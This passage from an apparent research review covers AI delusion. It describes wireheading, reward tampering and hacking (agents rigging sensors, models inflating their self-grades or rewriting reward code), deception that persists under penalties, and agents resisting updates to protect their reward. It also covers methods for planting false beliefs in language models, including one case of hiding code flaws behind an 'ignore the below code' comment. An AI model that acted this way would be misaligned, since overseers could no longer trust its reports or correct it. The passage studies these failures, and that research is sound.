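Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a firm choosing a price. In a version with invented numbers, a shop earns 5 a week at a high price and 6 at a low price. One hypothesis predicts 5 at the high price and 3 at the low price, and its rival predicts 2 and 6. Whenever the shop charges the high price, it earns about 5, as the first hypothesis predicted, so it charges the high price more often. With some early luck, it can end up charging the high price for good and earning 1 a week less than it would at the low price. Its forecast for the high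 price is correct, but it still believes the low price would earn only 3 because it has stopped trying it. Dai and colleagues expect that with many hypotheses, settling on one or a few will be more common than switching among all of them.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. For example, if a model cannot tell approval from accuracy, flattery gets good results, and these support the model's mistaken picture of what users want. They also derive conditions under which deception persists whatever the real penalties are, because no belief available to the model would justify stopping. They tested the behaviour of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, and report that safe and unsafe behaviour appeared where the theory predicted. These results don't establish that the models hold the beliefs the theory assigns to them, since another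 mechanism could produce the same pattern.

### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

Language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote, and this can lead to false certainty in another way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

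The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert opens one, it correctly expects a prize. Now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. It then applies what it learned from the expert:

P(prize in 1 | chose 1) = P(chose 1 | prize in 1) × P(prize in 1) / P(chose 1) = 1 × ½ / ½ = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is one half, because a random pick gives no information about the boxes.

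The mistake is in the term P(chose 1 | prize in 1) = 1, which is true of the expert but not of a model that is guessing. To correct it, Ortega and colleagues treat the model's own action as a causal intervention, written do(chose 1). This means that the choice did not depend on where the prize was, so the faulty term drops out:

P(prize in 1 | do(chose 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

The results of the action still count as evidence. If the model opens the box and a frog jumps out, it should learn from that.

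Finding a frog corrects the delusion at once, but with noisier feedback the delusion can last. Ortega and colleagues also modelled five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and loses. The loss is 3 to 1 evidence against machine 3 being the best. But the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, so it counts the choice as 6 to 1 evidence for machine 3 over any other machine. The net effect is 2 to 1 in favour, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one run of 20 rounds, the uncorrected model played machine 3, a bad one, 19 times and won 5 times. It settled on the best machine in only one of its three runs, whereas the corrected model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of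 its runs.

Of these results, this one comes closest to the working definition of delusion, because the model recognises each loss as evidence against its belief and still becomes more confident in that belief.

In a language model, the "actions" are words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, the model reads text that names Maxwell as the author. People who write such sentences usually know who the author is, so the model may infer that Maxwell wrote the paper and build on the guess. Gemini 3's remark that its newsletter was "a purely fictional scenario" could have had the same effect on what it wrote next. Transcripts of long-running agents such as Claude Mythos 5 could show whether they reinforce their own false beliefs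 in this way.

Douglas and colleagues point out that a bigger model would still have the problem, because even a perfect predictor of the expert has it. Training the model on its own attempts can help. They trained a small neural network to open a padlock with 15 switches, using games played by experts who always knew the code. Ten switches had the same setting in every game, but the other five varied, so the network could not infer their settings. It still predicted success after setting them. They then trained it further on its own games, with failures marked as failures. A measure of its delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 would mean that its predictions matched the facts. Its success rate barely changed, from 16% to 17%, so the training had mostly corrected its predictions.

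Developers already train their assistants partly on the assistants' own outputs, which may be one reason the problem is not worse. Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models. Marking failures is also essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is simply added back to its training data, training on it will confirm the model's delusions. They propose having an expert watch the model during training and show what the expert would have done after each choice the model makes. When a model learns from a fixed collection of old demonstrations, there is no expert to ask, and in 2021 they called that case an open problem.

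Some researchers think an agent should count its own choices as evidence. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If such an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself, its own choice is excellent evidence of what the copy will do, and treating the choice as an intervention would discard that evidence. The agents' predictions converge to the truth if their hypotheses include the real world with the agent in it. The model with the boxes doesn't meet this condition, because its data contain only choices made by an informed expert. On this view, its error is another case of misspecification, because it lacks the hypothesis that the chooser is guessing.

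### Whether the assumptions are too artificial

It's hard to find a rule that excludes the dogmatic prior, even though Leike and Hutter designed it to cause trouble and agree that it is unnatural. A rule could allow only priors from programming languages that translate easily into a standard one and back, but the dogmatic language can meet this condition. With ε = 0.1, running an ordinary program in it takes only 4 extra bits. Translating in the other direction mainly requires a description of the policy, which is short for a policy as simple as "do nothing". Someone would also have to choose the standard language, which raises the original problem again.

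More ordinary priors can also make an error permanent. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of research on choosing between options with unknown payoffs, describes proofs going back to 1974 that an optimal agent may never learn which option is best if it values future rewards less than present ones. Suppose a new machine pays out 60% of the time and a familiar one 50%, and the agent's best plan is to give up on the new one if its first three tries fail. The agent then has a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) of abandoning the better machine for good. According to the survey, an agent that weighs all future rewards equally does learn which option is best, but it must be willing to experiment for a very long time.

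Another objection is that real models are not AIXI. They cannot consider every computable world, and their starting assumptions come from training, not from a prior that someone wrote down. The dogmatic-prior theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a real model is to get stuck, but it does refute the idea that enough intelligence guarantees a correct view of the world. The same objection applies to the reassuring theorem that limits total prediction errors, because it is also about ideal reasoners. Self-delusion doesn't depend on AIXI, as the padlock network shows.

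Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion disappears if the observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. If the boxes were transparent, the model could see the prize and would learn nothing more from its own choice. They think this applies to many practical domains. However, it applies only where observations can settle the hidden question, and they may not settle whether the world is a simulation for an agent that expects any good simulation to look real. The observations also have to come from the world, and they do not if the agent can choose its own inputs, as it could with a hypothetical device called a delusion box.

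### The price of exploration

The dogmatic agent fails because it never tries anything else, so the natural repair is to make it explore. Leike proved that a version of Thompson sampling eventually performs about as well as possible in any environment on its list. With ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven would come from the ordinary forecast instead of hell. If the best plan for that draw differs from π, the agent tries it, and a single reward above zero proves that it was never in hell. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) proves that, when the options are independent, Thompson sampling makes on average at most twice as many mistakes as any other strategy. The average is over worlds drawn from the agent's own prior, so a bad prior weakens the guarantee. If the truth is missing from the list, Thompson sampling can lock on to a false hypothesis, as the agent of Dai and colleagues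 does.

Counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight, even though some are permanent. Leike describes a world with two actions, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever. The agent has no clue which is which, and no method of learning can do well because the agent can't undo its first choice. Even Leike's result on Thompson sampling is weaker than it seems, because an agent in an inescapable trap counts as performing optimally when all its actions are equally bad. To show that the agent's total losses stay relatively small, Leike has to assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

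Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it eventually acts optimally in every computable environment. They proved that if no course of action brings near-perfect rewards forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. For example, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The same holds for the deletion of every patient's records, so a hospital could not accept an agent that corrects its false beliefs by trying everything.

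A safer fix is to let the agent ask for help. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot by doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely asks. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved a related guarantee for worlds in which the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has seen. The average gap between its rewards and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

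This guarantee requires a competent mentor and a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. The improvement it guarantees can also be slow. The bound on the total shortfall grows with time T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constant factors, the bound on the average shortfall per step falls by a little less than half over the first million steps.

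When there is no mentor, an agent can sometimes decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives a method for deciding when to follow a standard policy and when to do nothing, for cases where some errors cannot be repaired. This helps when doing nothing is safe, but it may not be safe for the hospital agent, because skipping a security update can do as much harm as installing a forged one.

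Asking for help also depends on the agent's beliefs about the helper. The hospital agent thinks the staff are impostors, so it has no reason to ask them. An agent convinced that it is in another test may not find its situation unfamiliar.

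## Agents whose goals stop referring to the world

An agent can lose its grounding even while its beliefs stay accurate, because its goal can stop referring to the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. The designers wanted the passenger to arrive, but they gave the car a goal about the GPS reading.

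This is a form of wireheading. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains and neglected to eat.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal agents similar to AIXI would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They placed a device called a delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program, d. The world produces an observation o, but the agent receives d(o). At first d changes nothing, so the agent sees the world normally until it chooses a different program.

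They considered four agents, which differ in what they try to maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to set the reward to 1, the maximum. It can leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still sees the world.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal quickly, and judges from its observations whether it has succeeded. It programs the box to show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
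- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It has the box produce something predictable and shuts out the real world, which might surprise it.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The box would hide the world from it and teach it very little, so it does not keep using the box.

The first agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in every world that has no box. Using the box is therefore better once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists,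 and one that earns 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident, and they present their results as arguments, not full proofs.

They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best design for a general AI. However, it can get stuck watching random noise, because it looks for observations it cannot predict and noise never becomes predictable. In one *AIXIjs* demonstration, these agents start beside a tile that emits random observations and stop exploring so they can watch it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same problem and a version of the agent that avoids it by valuing only observations that change its beliefs.

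A wireheading agent may still be dangerous, because it can lose its supply of reward and so has a reason to protect it. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a simple program that earns no reward, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might also seek safety before using the delusion box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

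### When the measured reward is wrong

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward an agent deserves from the reward it sees. The agent's action leads to a state of the world, s. Someone judges that state by the true utility function u*, which gives each state a number for how good it is, and issues an inner reward, ř = u*(s). The agent never sees ř. It sees

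r = d_s(ř),

where d_s is the self-delusion function. This function is part of the state because the agent's actions can alter its own sensors. Normally d_s leaves the reward unchanged. If a chess-playing agent has rigged its sensor, however, d_s can turn the −1 for a lost game into a 1.

Rewards can also go wrong without any tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses an example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent learning a boat-racing game found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. This earned it a high observed reward, and it didn't need to be wrong about where the boat was to do so. But it lost every race, so its true reward was always 0.

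Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show that an agent cannot reliably avoid this problem just by aiming for the true reward and treating the observed reward only as evidence. For example, a household robot might get maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot may suspect that the shower reward is false, but for all it knows, the reward for baking cakes is the false one. They prove that if any kind of corruption is possible, every strategy has a worst-case loss of at least half the largest possible loss. An agent that aims for the true reward can do almost as badly as possible even when only a few states are corrupt and the environment is otherwise easy.

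The robot learns the shower's value only while standing in the shower, so it has nothing to check an inflated reading against. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues recommend letting the agent learn about a state without being in it, for example from a person's careful evaluation or from stories about how people behave. Without such a source, the robot is much like the dogmatic agent, which never sees the evidence that would correct it.

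Language models can fail in the same ways. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid games to text and gave models the grid and the available moves, but no description of the task. In a version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile to collect its reward. Its reasoning included the observation that it had been going back and forth, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48 on the hidden measure of real progress, compared with 13 for GPT-5-mini. Another game includes a simple delusion box, a bucket that makes all the tomato plants look watered. In that game, GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 13.3 and its hidden score was 3.4. Because the models had no description of the task, these scores don't show that they knowingly cheated.

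### An experiment in which models graded themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested wireheading more directly. They first proved that if an agent can always get a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and honest work earns at most some lower amount, manipulation is the better choice however much the agent values the future. They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

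- In Control, the reward was an external score for the answer.
- In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward.
- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was its reward.

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the model's control over its reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so cheating did not always replace the work.

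The gap of 0.55 in Honest looks more like a false belief than the extra inflation in Selfgrade does, because the model gained nothing from it. But some of the gap may come from the scoring method, which compares a summary's wording with a reference and can give a good summary a low score for using different words. The extra inflation in Selfgrade could arise without any belief about quality, since the model may simply have learned to write a high number. Africa and Ting did not test this, but researchers could ask the trained model which of its summaries need rewriting, because a model that believed its grades would not pick the bad ones.

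Evidence that models tamper with their own reward code is more limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. Such a series of tasks may not arise naturally, according to the review.

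Some alignment researchers object that the theory misdescribes trained models, because training a model with rewards doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. This is a good reason not to predict a model's behaviour directly from the delusion box, but the practical problem remains, because a model that writes itself high grades out of habit does the same damage as one that plans to collect reward.

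### Whether a wireheading agent is deluded

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent is not deluded under the working definition of delusion, because it remembers programming the delusion box and correctly predicts that its reward will be 1. Everitt and Hutter compare using the box to entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the most pleasant delusions and cut them off from the real world. Their reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine knowing what it was doing.

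Behaviour can help distinguish the two conditions. A car that knowingly exploits its GPS bug should still use its real position when it needs to, for instance to avoid a parked lorry. A car that believes it has arrived would unlock the doors and plan its next trip from the destination. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are harder to classify. They lose track of outside events because they replace what they observe, but they could still remember that they replaced it.

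Delusion proper can arise when an agent has to learn its goal. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess-playing agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent treats its reward as evidence about which goal is true. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show 1, only the second hypothesis fits the reading. It would then be certain that it was supposed to lose and would value the result at 1, so it chooses to lose rather than reach a neutral position.

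The agent had fixed the reading in advance, so the reading was not evidence, and the agent had accounted for this when it forecast its reward. Its new belief is false, guides its actions, and persists despite evidence the agent already has. Everitt and Hutter compare such an action to looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. As with biased reasoning in language models, what the agent stands to gain influences what it concludes.

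Their remedy forbids any action for which the agent's forecast of its reward differs from the forecast implied by its beliefs about the goal. If the agent loses, its beliefs about the goal imply only a one-third chance of a reward of 1. Rigging the sensor would make that reward certain, so the agent may not rig it. Losing is then worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the designer must supply suitable starting beliefs about the goal.

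### When the valued thing disappears from the agent's picture

A goal can also stop referring to anything in an agent's model of the world because the agent learns something true. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. Its beliefs are now more accurate, but it can no longer tell what would satisfy its goal. This is called an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, the set of things and states its model contains, has changed.

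De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new ontology into states in the old one and keeping the old utilities. The translation should let each ontology predict what the other predicts, as closely as possible. In a small test, an agent wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it thought had four locations, then discovered that there were five. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle location about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

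A false belief can cause the same crisis. If the hospital agent wrongly decides that the hospital is a simulation, its picture of the world may no longer contain patients, only data about them. It could then let people come to harm even though it values patients as much as before. De Blanc's method might prevent this because it matches states by how they behave rather than by their labels. If the agent thought the simulated patients behaved just like real ones, it would keep protecting them.

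### Defining the goal on a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a way to stop agents from choosing the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs. They are out of sight, but Hibbard infers that they are resting in the kitchen and cares whether they are actually well, so a pleasant but false picture of them would not satisfy him.

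In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch takes a random setting, keeps it for four steps, and then takes a new one. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it can predict three steps out of four and must guess the fourth, so it averages (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to feed itself false observations, it loses track of the switch and averages only 0.5, so it chooses not to use the box.

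Hibbard gives examples, not a general proof, and points out that an agent's incentive to keep observing depends on its uncertainty. Once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable world, it gains nothing from further observation. An agent that is wrongly certain also lacks this incentive, because it expects to gain nothing from checking.

The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the agent has to find something in its model that matches "John Smith". It may find nothing or pick the wrong thing. Çağatan and Zhao saw this kind of error when they trained small language models to cross an island. The models mistook water for the goal, probably because reaching either one ended the game. They lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering, so training reinforced the mistake.

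Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that defining an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world requires the model to be accurate. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. Similarly, a hospital agent with the goal of keeping the real staff in control would count locking them out as a success if it mistook them for impostors. Hibbard's proposal removes a motive for self-deception, but an agent with false beliefs can still act against its goal while believing it has achieved it.

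An agent whose reward depends on its own beliefs about the world can have a reason to protect a false belief. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed such agents. Updating an agent's predictive model can change how the reward function interprets its beliefs, and therefore which outcomes it will pursue. An agent that takes this into account may try to prevent updates to its model, possibly including those that would correct it. Designers can remove this incentive by making the agent plan as if its current model will stay in use. The reward function must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets.

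## Experiments that plant false beliefs in language models

Researchers can deliberately give a language model a false belief and then try to talk the model out of it. In these experiments, they know what the model believed beforehand and what changed, which outsiders have to guess when an agent goes wrong by itself.

### Training on documents that assert a falsehood

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. Suppose researchers want a model to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They start with a detailed description of a world where this is standard practice. A language model then lists kinds of documents that would mention it, such as textbooks and news stories, and writes and revises thousands of them. Finally, the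 researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents, meaning they continue its training with the new text. Because the documents are not conversations, a model that later recommends 450°F in a chat is applying information from them rather than copying a reply.

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents. Some of the falsehoods were altered news events, such as the claim that twelve countries bid for the 2034 World Cup (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that the answers to sums depend on where you are. After training, Haiku generally responded as if the altered events were true. It did so only partly for the most absurd claims, and the results depended on how the researchers asked. After training on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square),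 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but it picked the true account when given both the true and false ones.

A model may act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in code, and planted the false claim that human reviewers skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, although it nearly always judged the claim false when it compared it with a competing account. Stating the claim in the model's instructions had the same effect, so the behaviour is weak evidence of belief.

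### How deeply the models believed

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *Believe It or Not* whether models trained this way believe the falsehoods or only repeat them. They planted 24 falsehoods, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared document training with two other methods. The first put the falsehood in the model's standing instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The second, AlphaEdit, directly edits the weights that link a subject to a fact. AlphaEdit rarely produced a coherent belief, so the useful comparison is between document training and instructions.

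The researchers first checked whether the belief carried over to related questions. They asked a model that had learned the 450°F rule to write code for a smart oven, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. A second AI model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the fact. Both the trained and the instructed models used the falsehoods widely. The false cubic law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

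Slocum and colleagues told the models that recent training had taught them something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each falsehood in a four-turn debate. Models that had only read the falsehood in their instructions often gave it up, but the trained models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

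In the last test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones. It classified most of the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same with falsehoods that appeared only in the instructions, even though the models readily abandoned those falsehoods. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model does not hold it firmly. A stricter probe, whose training examples included other planted facts, detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

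How well a falsehood took hold depended largely on how plausible it was:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held up under challenge; the stricter probe missed all of them |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held up under challenge; the stricter probe missed three out of five |
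| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up under challenge, but the stricter probe caught it |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Affected some answers, but often gave way under scrutiny |

The results for the most recent events are less impressive than they look because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, and the original model often found the false version more likely before any training. Across all the falsehoods, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. This is worrying because the beliefs that concern safety researchers, such as "It is 2024" and "someone is testing me", are much easier for a model to accept than a new law of gravity.

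### Warnings that made little difference

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document, saying that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which claims were false. The notices weakened the models' belief only in the egregious falsehoods. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and recognised the documents as false.

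This comes close to the working definition of delusion, because the model could recognise the evidence against the claim but came to believe it anyway. However, the model failed to take account of the evidence during training, not while reasoning. Slocum and colleagues also trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the method before planting the falsehoods, and these models believed them just as much.

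In another version, the researchers told the model in the training conversations that the facts were false and that it must act as if they were true. Without that instruction, the trained model answered truthfully again. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed a role the model was playing without changing its ordinary answers.

The forum post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a false belief tied to one identity. After training on documents saying that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it, Qwen3-32B acted on the claim when its instructions called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. In a related experiment, the researchers trained the model on facts set in 2025 and on the claim that Qwen's knowledge ends in 2024. The model then refused questions as too recent slightly more often when its instructions called it Qwen than when they called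 it Claude. Testers who compare an agent with fresh copies of itself should therefore try the copies both with and without the agent's assigned identity.

These cases make it hard to say what such a model "really" believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, another forum post, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies that are difficult to check, and that measuring them is the core problem. Haiku fits this description, since it tended to use the cubic law of gravity in calculations but reject it when comparing explanations.

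### Beliefs changed by what the model reads

Most models treat a falsehood in their instructions as something they have been told, but training can change this. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different falsehoods, with each document's falsehood in a special field at the top. They then put new falsehoods in that field. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the falsehood without mentioning where it came from.

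On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and to 86% after 10,000. In some answers, the trained model made up authorities to support the claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. When a user disputed its beliefs, they still held up less well than those from ordinary document training. The experiment shows that training can make a model more credulous in general, as well as teach it particular errors.

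Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source of the falsehood. This raised the measured belief rate further, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the source.

True statements alone can also lead a model to a false belief. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,090 rumours from Twitter coverage of six news events. For each rumour, an attacking system selected truthful posts and arranged them to suggest the rumour without stating it. One set of posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo began, and later reported his death. Nothing in the posts established who died first, but in all five runs the model accepted that he was the first victim.

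Each model first interpreted the posts without being told the attacker's target rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance depended heavily on how the posts were arranged. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, it was 77.0% when the full attacking system revised and reordered its posts, and 26.8% when a single agent wrote them from one prompt.

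In a separate test on 223 misleading sets of posts, Hu and colleagues deleted the post that did most to make each model believe the rumour. The model then stopped believing it in 15.5% of the sets, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. Adding the same influential posts to ordinary news coverage did not consistently make models believe the rumour, so the posts' effect depended on the surrounding story.

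By the working definition, the unsupported conclusions measured in this study look more like errors of inference than delusions. They need not be false, the models had no strong evidence against them, and the models could partly correct them with help. Hu and colleagues built a checker that looks for any single post that would establish the claim. When they gave its assessment to four of the models, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. An agent could still begin to develop a delusion this way, by treating a connection it has guessed as something the evidence established.

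### Whether longer reasoning helps

Extra thinking did little to correct planted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues planted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. Letting it think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), made almost no difference. The model switched between the false and true versions within a single chain of thought in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still settled on the planted 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training gives models little incentive to criticise their deeply held beliefs.

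These results show that the false beliefs persisted through the chain of thought, but not that thinking entrenched them. If it had, the beliefs should have grown stronger as the chain of thought got longer, as in the slot-machine example of self-delusion. They stayed about the same, although they may already have been too strong to grow much more.

Hu and colleagues found some signs that asking for a chain of thought can increase a model's acceptance of the rumours, as it did in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B. They suggest that models may use the extra reasoning to elaborate a plausible first interpretation without checking its basis. However, they compared prompts that did and didn't ask for reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a model becomes more committed to its first answer over time.

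A more direct test would interrupt a model at several points in its reasoning, show it the same contrary evidence each time, and measure how much its belief changes. The test would need to cover much more than 1,200 tokens of work, because an agent's run can last ten hours or more.

### When changing one belief changes others

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google, tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2. The researchers recorded each model's average activations when it affirmed that it was conscious and when it denied it. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations while it answered surveys. Live Science covered the study in September 2026 in *If AI thinks it's conscious, it's more likely to believe in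 vampires*.

The models' ratings of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 7.04 out of 10. Their average score on 13 questions about ghosts, spirits and similar entities rose from 1.20 to 2.11. (The paper gives the scale as 0 to 3 in one place and 0 to 4 in another.) On life after death, where −1 means "no" and +1 means "yes", they moved from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. Kim and colleagues also removed the models' learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, which had similar but smaller effects.

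Not every answer became more human, despite the paper's title. The altered models rated the minds of technological objects at 6.82 out of 10, while people rated them at 1.86. The change may have made the models more inclined to agree with anything. Their ratings of human minds barely moved, from 7.00 to 7.11, which is evidence against this explanation, although those ratings were already high. Kim and colleagues say they have not tested whether the claim to be conscious causes the other changes. They measured only survey answers, so the study doesn't show that the models would act on these beliefs or keep them when shown contrary evidence.

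Document training can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a substance called "orrenite". Models given ordinary document training on a single falsehood became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained with the special field kept most of this ability. All the models did about as well as before on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the damage.

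These side effects probably weaken on topics further from the original subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports this pattern in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political shift was weaker on less closely related questions, but it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

### From planted beliefs to spontaneous ones

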